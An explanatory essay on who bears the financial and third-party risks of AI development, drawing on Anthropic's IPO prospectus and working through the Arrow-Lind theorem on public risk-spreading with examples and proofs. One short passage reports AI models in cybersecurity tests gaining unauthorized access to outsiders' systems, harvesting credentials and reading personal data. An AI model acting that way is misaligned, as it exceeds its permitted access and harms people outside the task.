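# Who should bear the risk of AI development: private firms or the public

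## The risks of AI development and who carries them now

Developing artificial intelligence (AI) puts at risk its funders' money and the welfare of people who had no part in it. The question of who should bear those risks arose plainly in October 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned prospective shareholders that an AI catastrophe might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

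Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models), gave this warning in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must file in the United States before it first sells stock to the public. As Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), it also told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." If neither the company nor its insurers can pay for harm on that scale, the public will probably bear it. A well-known argument in economics suggests that this may not be a bad thing. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind published a theorem on when a government can bear risk at almost no cost. Much depends on whether the theorem's conditions hold for AI, and on which risk is being considered.

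### Money at risk and people at risk

Press coverage of Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the open market, tended to combine two worries. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), for instance, covered both investors' fear of an AI bubble and public fear for lives and livelihoods. Different people carry these risks, and on different terms.

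Financial risk is the chance that those who fund AI development lose their money. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic has made about $750 billion in computing commitments. Some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. If demand is lower than expected, the company will pay for idle machines. If it misses an obligation, it could also default on other contracts, have to repay its debts early and lose access to computing power.

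Anthropic's shareholders bore some financial risk on the first day of trading. The company sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026). Anyone who bought at the opening price was down about 13 percent by the close.

Third-party risk is the chance that AI harms people who neither built nor bought it. In a small example from the same prospectus, Mills reported that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had discovered to obtain administrator access, collected further credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. That finding is relevant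 to judging the models, but it does little to help the person whose data they accessed. The most extreme third-party risk is human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put its probability at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labor market. The kind of risk affects who pays when third parties are harmed. If a fraudster uses a model to write scams, the developer contributes to the victim's loss only indirectly, and a worker whose occupation shrinks may have nobody to sue.

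Harm to outsiders costs investors money only when a court, a regulator or a contract makes the developer pay for it. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus covers job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe, but as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a business school dean, keeps a register of AI harms with 103 entries, many of them harms that people suffered without consenting or getting anything in return. One example is a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. He wants the company to also file a "Public Risk Statement" for everyone other than investors.

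This seems right as a description of the accounting, but it is a little unfair as criticism of the prospectus, since a prospectus is meant to inform investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct materially affects, but that duty is not a promise to compensate them.

### Where a large loss lands

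Shareholders bear losses first. Their shares can fall to zero, but the law does not normally let creditors or victims pursue them for more. At the end of Anthropic's first trading day, the most its shareholders could normally lose was roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' figures. Much of that value reflects profits that investors expect in later years, so it is not a fund for paying damages. A disaster large enough to produce enormous claims would probably destroy many of those expectations in the same week.

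Only a company's shareholders and insurers bear its ordinary losses. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, less than 0.1% of its later market value. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not fully cover the settlement.

Insurers come next, and they pay only up to the limits of their policies. In practice an insurer often pays well before the shareholders have lost everything, so the limits matter more than the order. The limits look low. Writing in Tufts Now, cybersecurity policy professor Josephine Wolff cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover for emerging AI risks as its litigation might require. Some AI companies have considered "self-insuring," which means setting aside investors' funds for claims, but that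 returns the risk to the shareholders. Sellers reported that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

Once the company's assets and insurance run out, the remaining loss falls on its creditors and victims. In a bankruptcy, lenders, suppliers and injured people all claim against the same assets, and lenders with collateral usually collect first. Taxpayers come last, and they pay only if the state compensates the victims or rescues the company or its lenders.

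A hypothetical developer has $150 billion of assets, $50 billion of unsecured debt and $2 billion of liability insurance, so its shares are worth about $100 billion. One of its models causes $300 billion of harm, and a court orders the company to pay the full amount. After the insurer pays its $2 billion, the company owes lenders and victims $348 billion but has only $150 billion of assets. Lenders and victims rank equally, so each receives about 43 cents per dollar owed.

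| Who carries the loss | If the state stays out | If the state compensates the victims in full |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Insurer | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Lenders | $28 billion | $28 billion |
| Victims | $170 billion | $0 |
| Taxpayers | $0 | $170 billion |

The example overstates how much the company could pay, because it assumes the company's assets keep their full value after the disaster. Even so, the victims bear more than half of the loss if the state doesn't intervene. A purely financial failure, such as a glut of unused data centers, would have no such victims, but the losses would otherwise fall in the same order, first on shareholders, then on the lenders and suppliers the developer owes, and then perhaps on taxpayers.

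Both columns add up to $300 billion, so public compensation has moved the loss without shrinking it. The second column could still be cheaper than the first in a sense that requires some elementary risk theory to explain.

### What a gamble costs

Suppose a household with an income of $50,000 faces a coin toss in which it gains $5,000 on heads and loses $5,000 on tails. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here that is half of $55,000 plus half of $45,000, or $50,000, the same as the household's income without the toss. A risk-neutral household, which judges a gamble only by its expected value, would not care whether the toss went ahead.

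Most households would care, because losing $5,000 means giving up things that matter more than the things an extra $5,000 would buy. Economists express this with a utility function, a curve that relates income to well-being and rises less steeply as income grows. A person with such a curve is risk-averse, which means they would rather receive the expected value of a gamble for certain than take the gamble.

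HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, a reference text on the history of economics, defines two measures that follow from this. The certainty equivalent is the sure income that the household would find exactly as good as the gamble. The cost of risk, which economists usually call the risk premium, is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent. This is the amount the household would give up, beyond any expected loss, to be rid of the gamble.

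For small gambles there is a simple approximation:

cost of risk = *a* × variance / 2

The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from the expected value. Both outcomes of the coin toss are $5,000 from the expected value, so the variance is 5,000 squared, or 25 million. The household's aversion to risk is measured by *a*. If *a* is 0.00004 per dollar, each additional $1,000 of income reduces the value of one more dollar by about 4 percent. The cost of risk is then 0.00004 × 25,000,000 / 2, or $500, and the certainty equivalent is $49,500. The household would pay up to $500 to avoid this fair bet.

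The formula comes from the economist John Pratt's 1964 paper *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, reprinted in a later handbook (Pratt, 2013). The measure *a* is named after both Pratt and Kenneth Arrow. In the derivation, *w* is income, *z* is a gamble with an expected value of zero, *c* is the cost of risk and *u* is utility. By definition, *u*(*w* − *c*) equals the average of *u*(*w* + *z*).

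- On the left, a small certain loss lowers utility by its size times the worth of a dollar, which gives roughly *u*(*w*) − *c* × *u*′(*w*).
- On the right, gains and losses cancel except for the effect of the curve's bend, which gives roughly *u*(*w*) + *u*″(*w*) × variance / 2.

Setting the two sides equal yields *c* = −(*u*″/*u*′) × variance / 2, and −*u*″/*u*′ is the number *a*.

Setting *a* at 0.00004 is a judgment, though a defensible one. Multiplying *a* by income gives relative risk aversion, which does not depend on the currency and is 2 for this household. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates of it from 92 studies and found that publication bias had inflated them. In the preprint, they put the corrected mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. A value of 1 would halve the cost of the coin toss to $250 and 7 would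 raise it to $1,750, so any dollar figure for the cost of risk is at least that uncertain.

According to the HET Website, Arrow supposed that people mind a given gamble less as they grow richer. If relative risk aversion stays at 2, the same $5,000 toss costs a household $250 if its income is $100,000 and $1,000 if its income is $25,000.

The approximation is fairly accurate for the losses of a bad year but far too low for ruinous ones. Suppose the household on $50,000 faces a 1 percent chance of losing $45,000. The expected loss is $450, and the formula puts the cost of risk on top of that at about $400. If utility is minus one divided by income, which gives the same *a* at $50,000, the exact cost of risk is about $3,700, some nine times as much.

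### Three groups called "the public"

Proposals to have the public bear the risk of AI often don't specify who the public is. The term covers at least three groups: taxpayers, who fund whatever the state pays out; victims, who suffer harm without compensation; and small investors and pension savers, who own stakes in AI companies, sometimes without having chosen them.

The third group is growing. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its offering for retail investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). With 980 million shares on sale at $83, that comes to as much as $16 billion. Anthropic was not in the S&P 500 when trading began, so savers whose pensions track the index did not yet own its shares through those pensions. They did own Microsoft and Nvidia, which also depend heavily on AI.

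One person can be a victim, a shareholder and a taxpayer, but the interests of these groups conflict. Large damages awards help victims at the expense of small shareholders. A public compensation fund also helps victims, but taxpayers pay for it. If the state rescues a failing developer, taxpayers' money may protect pension savers without helping anyone the company has injured. The groups also differ in what they agreed to. Retail investors chose to risk their money in the hope of a return, while someone whose data a model opened during a test made no such choice.

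A dollar of risk also costs some groups more than others. A loss that falls on a few poor victims hurts far more than the same sum taken in small amounts from millions of taxpayers, so having the public bear a risk might lower its total cost. If the household hands its $5,000 coin toss to a neighbor with the same income and the same aversion to risk, the neighbor bears the same $500 cost of risk. If the two households split the toss instead, each stands to win or lose $2,500. The variance for each falls to a quarter, so the cost of risk falls to $125 each, or $250 in total. For AI, the question is which risks would cost less in total if the public took them over, and which would only move from one party to another.

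## The Arrow-Lind theorem: when a government can ignore risk

Splitting the $5,000 coin toss between two households cut the total cost of risk from $500 to $250. That total would fall to $50 with ten households and to 50 cents with a thousand. The toss itself is as risky as before, because the households together still gain or lose $5,000. Arrow and Lind applied this arithmetic to governments.

In private markets, investors pay less than the expected value for an uncertain return. Arrow and Lind (1970), in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, asked whether a government should mark down its own investments in the same way. Economists disagreed, as Ahsan and Tsigaris (2002) recount in *Measuring the Social Discount Rate under Uncertainty*. Jack Hirshleifer thought a public project should be marked down like a private one of similar risk. Paul Samuelson and William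 Vickrey thought the government could ignore the risk, because it holds so many projects that their good and bad results cancel out.

Arrow and Lind also concluded that the government could ignore the risk, but for a different reason. They showed that when enough taxpayers share a project, the total cost of risk is close to zero, even if the government has only that one project. The government can then be risk-neutral even though every taxpayer is risk-averse.

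### What the theorem assumes

Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, list three conditions from the original paper:

- The government takes all the project's benefits and pays all its costs, then passes the net return on to people by raising or lowering their taxes.
- The net return is statistically independent of the income each person would have had without the project. News that the project had failed would be no guide to whether a particular taxpayer was having a bad year.
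- Each person's share of the net return shrinks toward zero as the population grows.

Arrow and Lind formally proved the result only for identical taxpayers, but they stated that it holds more widely as long as everyone's share becomes small enough. They did not need to assume that financial markets work well. According to Ahsan and Tsigaris, the result holds even where people cannot diversify their own investments.

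The requirement that the government pay all the costs is hard to meet for AI. If a state-owned model corrupts a hospital's records and the state pays no compensation, the hospital and its patients bear the whole loss, and public ownership spreads none of it. Foldes and Rees note that Arrow and Lind themselves called it unrealistic to tax all benefits and compensate all losses. Arrow and Lind would value benefits that stay in private hands, such as farmers' gains from a public irrigation scheme, according to the recipients' own attitude to risk. By the same logic, the cost of uncompensated harm should include the victims' full cost of risk.

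In the earlier example of the bankrupt developer, if the government fully compensated the victims for their $170 billion of losses, each of 250 million taxpayers would pay $680. The theorem can apply only to the part of a loss that the state takes over.

### The proof for equal shares

Let *S* be the standard deviation of the project's net return, which is the square root of its variance and measures how far the return typically falls from its expected value. If *n* people hold equal shares, the standard deviation of each share is *S*/*n* and its variance is *S*²/*n*². Putting that variance into the earlier formula for the cost of risk gives, for each person:

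cost of one share = *aS*² / (2*n*²)

There are *n* such shares, so the total is:

total cost of risk = *aS*² / (2*n*)

As *n* grows, this total falls toward zero along with each person's cost, because the cost of risk is proportional to the square of the stake. Doubling the number of people halves each stake and cuts each person's cost to a quarter, so the total cost halves. The total expected gain stays the same, because twice as many people each expect half as much.

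Suppose an AI project has an expected gain of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $100 billion. If its returns follow a bell curve, the project has about a 46 percent chance of losing money. Suppose also that everyone involved is as averse to risk as the household on $50,000, so *a* is 0.00004.

Suppose ten million private investors consider funding the project. Each would have an expected gain of $1,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and a cost of risk of 0.00004 × 100,000,000 / 2, or $2,000. That is twice the expected gain, so they should refuse. If 250 million taxpayers share the project instead, each has an expected gain of $40 and a cost of risk of $3.20, so they should accept.

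| People sharing the project | Expected gain each | Standard deviation each | Cost of risk each | Total cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $20 billion |
| 20 million | $500 | $5,000 | $500 | $10 billion |
| 100 million | $100 | $1,000 | $20 | $2 billion |
| 250 million | $40 | $400 | $3.20 | $0.8 billion |

The project breaks even at 20 million people, when each of them faces a gamble about as large as the household's original coin toss.

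The result for taxpayers is much more robust than the result for investors. The example uses a relative risk aversion of 2, but estimates range from about 1 to 7. Over that range, the taxpayers' total cost is between $0.4 billion and $2.8 billion, always well below the expected gain. The investors' total cost is between $10 billion and $70 billion, and they would be indifferent to the project at $10 billion. Investors also tend to be richer than the average taxpayer. If their incomes were $200,000 and their relative risk aversion were still 2, their total cost would be $5 billion and they should fund the project themselves.

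The example covers only financial risk. Its $100 billion standard deviation measures how much money the project's owners might gain or lose, and excludes harm to other people.

### A more general proof

Foldes and Rees's proof doesn't need the approximation used above or the assumption that taxpayers are identical. Let *x* be a person's income without the project, *r* the project's whole effect on that income after taxes, and *u* the person's utility, with E standing for the expected value. The person gains from the project if E[*u*(*x* + *r*)] is greater than E[*u*(*x*)].

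1. The change in utility equals *r* multiplied by the slope of the utility curve somewhere between *x* and *x* + *r*. The person therefore gains if E[*r* × *u*′(*x* + *θr*)] is positive, where *θ* is some number between 0 and 1.
2. Multiplying by the population *n* does not change the sign, so the condition becomes E[*nr* × *u*′(*x* + *θr*)] > 0. With equal shares, *nr* is simply the return on the whole project.
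3. As *n* grows, *r* shrinks to zero while *nr* settles at some limit *R*. The slope at *x* + *θr* approaches the slope at *x*, and the condition becomes E[*R* × *u*′(*x*)] > 0.
4. Because *R* and *x* are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values: E[*R*] × E[*u*′(*x*)] > 0. More income always raises utility, so the slope is always positive, and all that remains is E[*R*] > 0.

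In a large enough population, a person gains from the project if and only if its expected effect on their income is positive. Risk aversion stops mattering at step 3 because it comes from the bend in the utility curve, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch.

The proof also helps show which projects fall outside the theorem. Step 3 fails if *nr* never settles, and Foldes and Rees give the example of a public good, whose benefit to each person stays the same however many others enjoy it. It also fails for a public bad, a harm that each person suffers in full, and for projects that must grow with the population, such as an electricity grid. If doubling the population doubles *S*, each person's stake stays the same size and the total cost of risk doubles. An AI service that needed more data centers as it gained users would be similar. A growing population also doesn't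 reduce the cost of risk when the gains or losses fall on a small group, because each member's share stays large.

Magill (1984), in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, extended the result to people with different incomes and preferences, and found a case in which it fails completely. Suppose the project is everyone's only source of income, and each person's utility is the logarithm of that income. Halving a person's share then halves their income, so the gamble stays as large relative to what they have. In Magill's example, if the logarithm of the return has a standard deviation of 0.5, everyone values their share at about 12 percent below its expected value, whether there are a thousand people or a billion. No present AI project is anyone's only income in this sense, but a country that came to depend on AI for most of its output would be closer to Magill's case than to Arrow and Lind's.

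Foldes and Rees mainly object to step 4. Governments put the money from projects into a budget that must balance, so the effect reaches people through taxes and spending rather than a separate dividend for each project. If a successful project lets the government cut a proportional income tax, people with a larger share of national income receive more of the benefit. That share also determines how well off they were to begin with, so *r* and *x* are linked even if the project's total return is unrelated to the state of the economy. To break the link, Foldes and Rees had to assume that project benefits go untaxed and that the government keeps none of them to finance its spending. They concluded that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances.

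That seems too strong for at least one realistic case. Suppose the government uses the entire return to change the rate of a proportional income tax. Each person then receives the project's return multiplied by their share of national income. If the return is independent of those shares and of incomes generally, the expected value in step 4 still splits in two, so a positive expected return is still enough to show that everyone gains. But people would pay less for the project than the expected value of their tax cut, because the larger cuts come when they are already doing well. A direct link between the project's return and people's incomes would weaken the result further.

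### Spreading is different from pooling

Samuelson and Vickrey reached Arrow and Lind's conclusion through risk pooling, or combining many separate gambles so that good and bad outcomes offset each other. In a passage quoted by Ahsan and Tsigaris, Samuelson observed that General Motors could borrow more cheaply than the smaller American Motors because it pooled more independent risks. He added that the whole nation, which he called "We, Inc.," pooled risk even better.

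Arrow and Lind relied on risk spreading, which divides one gamble among many people. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes their statement that the result arises "not because the government is able to pool investments" but because it distributes the risk of any one investment widely. Spreading works even for a single project if a great many people share the risk, whereas pooling requires many projects with independent results.

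Samuelson had shown how easy it is to confuse the two. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson (1963) describes offering some colleagues at lunch a coin toss on which they would win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. He reasoned that the law of averages would make him almost certain to come out ahead.

He was right that he would probably make money. He needed to win only 34 of the 100 tosses to profit, and Samuelson put the probability of that at over 99 percent. But he could also lose as much as $10,000, and someone who cares about expected utility has to weigh how bad each outcome is as well as how likely. Samuelson proved that a person who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach must also refuse the series. After 99 tosses only one remains, which the person would refuse,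 so 100 tosses are worse than 99. By the same argument, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. Samuelson called the mistake a "fallacy of large numbers."

The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which would have divided the original gamble instead of multiplying it, as his proposal did. Samuelson made the same point about an insurance company that covers ships. When the company doubles the number of ships, it also doubles the most it can lose. If each owner instead sells half of their shares to a new owner, each bears less risk even though the company insures no more ships. Samuelson described this mechanism seven years before Arrow and Lind's paper and gave the same reason for it, that the bend in the utility curve hardly matters when the stakes are small.

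The theorem about repeated bets has limits, some of which Samuelson acknowledged in a footnote. A person who refuses a bet now might accept it when richer, and a long series could then be worth taking. Ross (1999) went further in *Adding Risks*, showing that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with maximizing expected utility, and quite common. The colleague's preferences may therefore have been sensible, but being nearly certain of a profit was not enough to justify his answer.

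To see the difference in the AI example, suppose the 250 million taxpayers take on a hundred independent projects, each like the one above. The chance that they lose money overall falls from 46 percent to about 16 percent. But the variance is a hundred times larger, so their total cost of risk rises from $0.8 billion to $80 billion, which is still $0.8 billion per project. Pooling the projects makes an overall loss less likely but doesn't reduce the cost of risk per project, which is low only because there are so many taxpayers.

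Pooling can lower the cost of risk when people divide a fixed sum among more projects, as a saver does by buying an index fund. The scope for this in AI is limited because there are few frontier developers, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt them all at once. Any case for having the public bear these developers' financial risk probably rests on spreading it among many taxpayers.

### Why listed companies are not already risk neutral

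The theorem's algebra does not require the risk-bearer to be a government. Sharpe and Tani, in *Size Matters*, describe the theorem as the public-sector version of a familiar result about insurance syndicates, groups whose members share the gains and losses from insuring others. As a syndicate gains members whose incomes are unrelated to its results, it behaves more like a risk-neutral investor. A listed company with millions of shareholders ought to do the same. If so, a government would have no advantage over the stock market, and the public would have no reason to take over a developer's financial risk.

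Arrow and Lind accepted that managers acting for shareholders with small stakes "would essentially ignore risks" and choose the investments with the highest expected returns (quoted in Bednarek and Moszoro, 2013, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem Revisited*). But they argued that real companies do not fit this description. Some shareholders own such large blocks that the company makes up much of their wealth. Managers have careers and pay that depend on the company's results, and they cannot spread that risk over millions of people, so they may turn down gambles that their shareholders would welcome.

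Large blocks of shares matter more than they might seem to, because the formula squares each person's share. When shares are unequal, the total cost of risk is *aS*²/2 multiplied by the sum of the squared shares. Suppose 250 million people own the $10 billion project, but 1 percent of them hold half of it. Each of those 2.5 million large holders has a standard deviation of $20,000 and a cost of risk of $8,000. The total cost is about $20 billion, nearly all of it borne by the large holders, and is roughly what ten million investors with equal shares would bear. The large holders would probably be richer than the rest, which would lower the figure, but the number of shareholders is clearly a poor measure of how well a company spreads its risk.

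Bednarek and Moszoro measured ownership with the same sum of squares, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. In their data on American listed companies from 1980 to 2011, ownership of the average company was as concentrated as if five equal shareholders held it. This figure overstates the problem because many large shareholders are funds that invest for thousands of savers. But AI companies can be closely held even after a record stock market debut. The shares Anthropic sold in its offering made up only about 5 percent of the company.

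Bednarek and Moszoro also tested whether dispersed ownership makes companies behave as Arrow and Lind's argument predicts. Companies with more dispersed owners had higher share prices relative to their earnings. Their managers invested more in fixed assets and held less cash, as people who worry less about risk would.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Two other measures of managers' caution, based on short-term finances and debt, did not fit the prediction. Ownership and share prices also influenced each other, so it is hard to tell how much dispersion itself raised the price. And managers whom no large shareholder is watching may invest heavily because they like running a bigger company, a possibility Bednarek and Moszoro mention as "empire building." If this explains the data, dispersed ownership has produced weak supervision as well as tolerance for risk.

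Even if Arrow and Lind are right about companies, the government's advantage is only a matter of degree. *Institutional Economics Meets the Cost of Capital*, a paper on public and private infrastructure finance, summarizes Arrow and Lind's contrast as one between taxpayers and "relatively concentrated" private investors. A company can narrow that gap by selling shares to more people, including people abroad, whereas a national government can tax mainly its own residents. Officials also have careers to protect, so a minister who expects to be blamed for a failed AI project may be as cautious as a chief executive.

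### If taxpayers could choose their shares

Unlike shareholders, who choose how much of a company to own, the taxpayers in Arrow and Lind's model must take equal shares. Economists later extended the model to let taxpayers choose their shares, and in that version a very large population is not enough to make the risk negligible for society.

Suppose the whole project has an expected benefit *B*, and people can buy shares in it at a price of *p* for the whole. A person who buys a fraction *s* expects to gain *s*(*B* − *p*) and bears a cost of risk of *as*²*S*²/2. The best choice is:

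*s* = (*B* − *p*) / (*aS*²)

If the price equals the expected benefit, no risk-averse person will buy a share, however many others are sharing the project, because a share carries some risk and offers no reward for it. For people to buy the whole project, the price has to be lower than the expected benefit by *aS*²/*n*. This discount is twice the total cost of risk in Arrow and Lind's version. Buyers weigh the discount against the cost of the risk they add by buying slightly more, and because the cost of risk rises with the square of the holding, each extra unit costs twice the average.

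The discount shrinks as the population grows, so the gap between the two versions can be small in practice, but it can still decide whether a project goes ahead. Suppose an AI project has an expected benefit of $10 billion, a standard deviation of $100 billion and a price of $9 billion. With 250 million taxpayers, the total cost of risk is $0.8 billion, less than the expected profit of $1 billion, so a government following Arrow and Lind should build it. If the same taxpayers bought shares voluntarily, they would fund the whole project only at a price of $8.4 billion or less. At $9 billion they would buy about five-eighths of it, and the government would have to raise the rest through compulsory taxes.

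## Independence: when AI's returns move with the whole economy

When 250 million taxpayers share the $10 billion AI project, each has an expected gain of $40 with a standard deviation of $400. The calculations so far have assumed that the project's success is independent of taxpayers' other income. Suppose instead that each share gains $440 in a good year for the economy and loses $360 in an equally likely bad year. The household that averages $50,000 earns $60,000 in a good year and $40,000 in a bad one.

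If the household's utility is again minus one divided by its income, a dollar is worth 2.25 times as much to it in a bad year as in a good one. Losing $360 in a bad year therefore hurts as much as losing $810 in a good year, and a gain of $440 doesn't make up for that. The household should refuse its share, even though the expected gain is still $40 and the possible loss is less than 1 percent of its income.

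When AI's returns move with the income of the whole economy, their risk is systematic. Nobody can diversify it away, because bad years affect everyone at once.

### The cost that remains however many people share

Let *x* be a person's income without the project and *Z* the project's total net return, of which each of *n* people receives *Z*/*n*. The covariance of *Z* and *x* measures how much they move together. It equals their correlation, a number between −1 and 1, multiplied by both standard deviations.

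1. With the project, the variance of a person's income is Var(*x*) + 2Cov(*Z*, *x*)/*n* + *S*²/*n*².
2. The person faced Var(*x*) anyway, so the project adds only the other two terms. Multiplying them by *a*/2 gives each person's added cost of risk, *a*Cov(*Z*, *x*)/*n* + *aS*²/(2*n*²).
3. Multiplying by *n* people gives the total:

total cost of risk = *a* × Cov(*Z*, *x*) + *aS*²/(2*n*)

Arrow and Lind showed that the second term is negligible in a large population. The first term does not contain *n*. Doubling the number of taxpayers halves the amount each bears, so the total stays the same.

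For the $10 billion project, *S* is $100 billion and *a* is 0.00004. If the project's correlation with a typical income is 0.3 and that income has a standard deviation of $2,000, the first term is 0.00004 × 0.3 × $100 billion × 2,000, or $2.4 billion. The $0.8 billion that remains after spreading brings the total to $3.2 billion, so the project is still worthwhile. With a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of $10,000, the first term alone is $32 billion, and the project is no longer worthwhile.

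| Correlation with incomes | Income varies by $2,000 | Income varies by $5,000 | Income varies by $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −$2.4 billion | −$6 billion | −$12 billion |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.3 | $2.4 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| 0.8 | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $32 billion |

On an income of $50,000, a standard deviation of $2,000 is 4 percent, roughly the scale of a recession, while $10,000 is 20 percent, closer to a depression. Only swings that people share count, because variation from illness or promotion raises the standard deviation of a worker's income and lowers the correlation in the same proportion, leaving the covariance unchanged.

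The answer now depends heavily on how much people dislike risk. The independent project was worthwhile for taxpayers at every level of relative risk aversion from 1 to 7. With a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of $2,000, a relative risk aversion of 7 raises the total cost to $11.2 billion, which is more than the expected gain. The project with the $32 billion cost isn't worthwhile even at a relative risk aversion of 1.

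Public ownership also loses some of its advantage. Moving the project from ten million private investors to 250 million taxpayers cuts the second term from $20 billion to $0.8 billion, but the first term stays the same if both groups have similar incomes and attitudes to risk.

Magill proved a more general version, in which the remaining cost is the average link between the project's returns and each person's income. Greater volatility lowers the value of a project that does well in booms, but raises the value of one that does well in slumps, because its gains then offset more of people's other losses.

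### Beta and the misreading of the theorem

Economists usually express systematic risk as a project's beta, or how strongly its returns rise and fall with total consumption. Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, defines it as an elasticity. If a 1 percent fall in total consumption reduces a project's net benefit by 2 percent, its beta is 2. For small risks, the cost that spreading can't remove is then:

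cost as a share of the expected benefit = relative risk aversion × beta × variance of consumption growth

With a relative risk aversion of 2, a beta of 1 and a standard deviation of 4 percent, the cost of the risk is 2 × 0.04², or about 0.3 percent of the benefit. A government could reasonably ignore that when planning a road. If the standard deviation is 20 percent, the cost rises to 8 percent of the benefit.

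Fixed costs can make beta much larger. Suppose a data center operator expects revenue of $110 billion and has fixed costs of $100 billion. A 1 percent fall in revenue cuts the expected $10 billion gain by $1.1 billion, or 11 percent, so revenue with a beta of 1 produces a net gain with a beta of 11. The minimum payments in some of Anthropic's computing agreements also raise beta.

Arrow and Lind acknowledged this limit, writing in a passage Gollier quotes that their results depend on the returns being "independent of other components of national income." Many governments and economists nevertheless took the theorem to mean that a state could ignore the risk of any project. In *Discount Rates for Public Investment Under Uncertainty* (1972), the economist Agnar Sandmo contrasted Arrow and Lind's conclusion with Hirshleifer's. Gollier credits Sandmo with stating that the theorem holds only when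 beta is zero.

Baumstark and Gollier (2014) make the same correction in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*. They argue that a "fallacious interpretation" of the theorem made risky public projects look too cheap, which helped expand the public sector in several Western countries over four decades. Gollier's later model suggests that if everyone valued all investments at a single discount rate regardless of beta, the loss would be equivalent to a permanent 15 to 45 percent cut in consumption. That estimate covers private as well as public investment, and the model includes rare economic catastrophes, so it gives little indication of how much governments have lost in practice.

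Systematic risk can't be ignored just because a public project is small compared with the economy. A project one-tenth the size has one-tenth the covariance with incomes but also one-tenth the expected benefit, so systematic risk reduces its value by the same fraction. According to the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, the British Treasury's guidance on appraising projects defends ignoring this risk on the grounds that most public projects are small. A better defense is that consumption ordinarily fluctuates only modestly, but this defense holds only for projects without a high beta.

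### How taxes create a link

Foldes and Rees object that taxes can tie a project's returns to people's incomes, and a small example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose national income is steady, but a household's income is either $60,000 or $40,000 with equal probability. The government passes on the AI project's return by cutting a proportional income tax, and the average household can expect $40. This household can expect $48 in its good year but only $32 in its bad year, when it needs the money more. With the same utility curve as before, it would value the tax cut at about $37, 8 percent less than the expected $40. This discount would remain however large the population grew.

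The effect can also work in the public's favor. Foldes and Rees note in passing that public finance may create a negative correlation between a project's benefits and people's disposable incomes, in which case ignoring taxes understates the project's value. Spending the returns on unemployment benefits would create such a correlation. So would covering an expected loss with a proportional tax, because each household would pay most in its best years. An expected bill of $40 would then burden households about as much as a certain bill of $37.

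If the government keeps tax rates fixed and changes its spending, the project's return affects each person through their share of that spending. For the theorem to hold exactly, the return must be independent of many variables, including private income per head, public spending per head and how much each person benefits from that spending. Foldes and Rees found no theoretical reason to rule this out, but no obvious evidence that it happens.

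An 8 percent discount would rule out few good projects. The fiscal problem is more serious when AI's returns affect the tax base. If an AI slump reduces wages, profits and capital gains, tax revenue falls in the same year that the state's AI project loses money. The government must then raise taxes, cut spending or borrow when households are already worse off. Borrowing would delay the cost, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that rising global public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks.

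### AI's weight in the economy

Foldes and Rees gave infrastructure and "basic" industries as examples of investments whose returns are highly correlated with national income. AI is beginning to resemble them. In the first half of 2025, investment in information equipment and software accounted for an unusually high share of US growth, according to S&P Global (2025), and rose to its largest share of US output since 2000.

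By October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected global growth of 3.1 percent that year, with AI investment offsetting an energy shock from war in the Middle East, as Lawder (2026) reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*. The gains were concentrated. The United States and China accounted for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to Kurtenbach (2026) in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. An AI project's beta may therefore be higher for American taxpayers than for those of a country with little AI investment.

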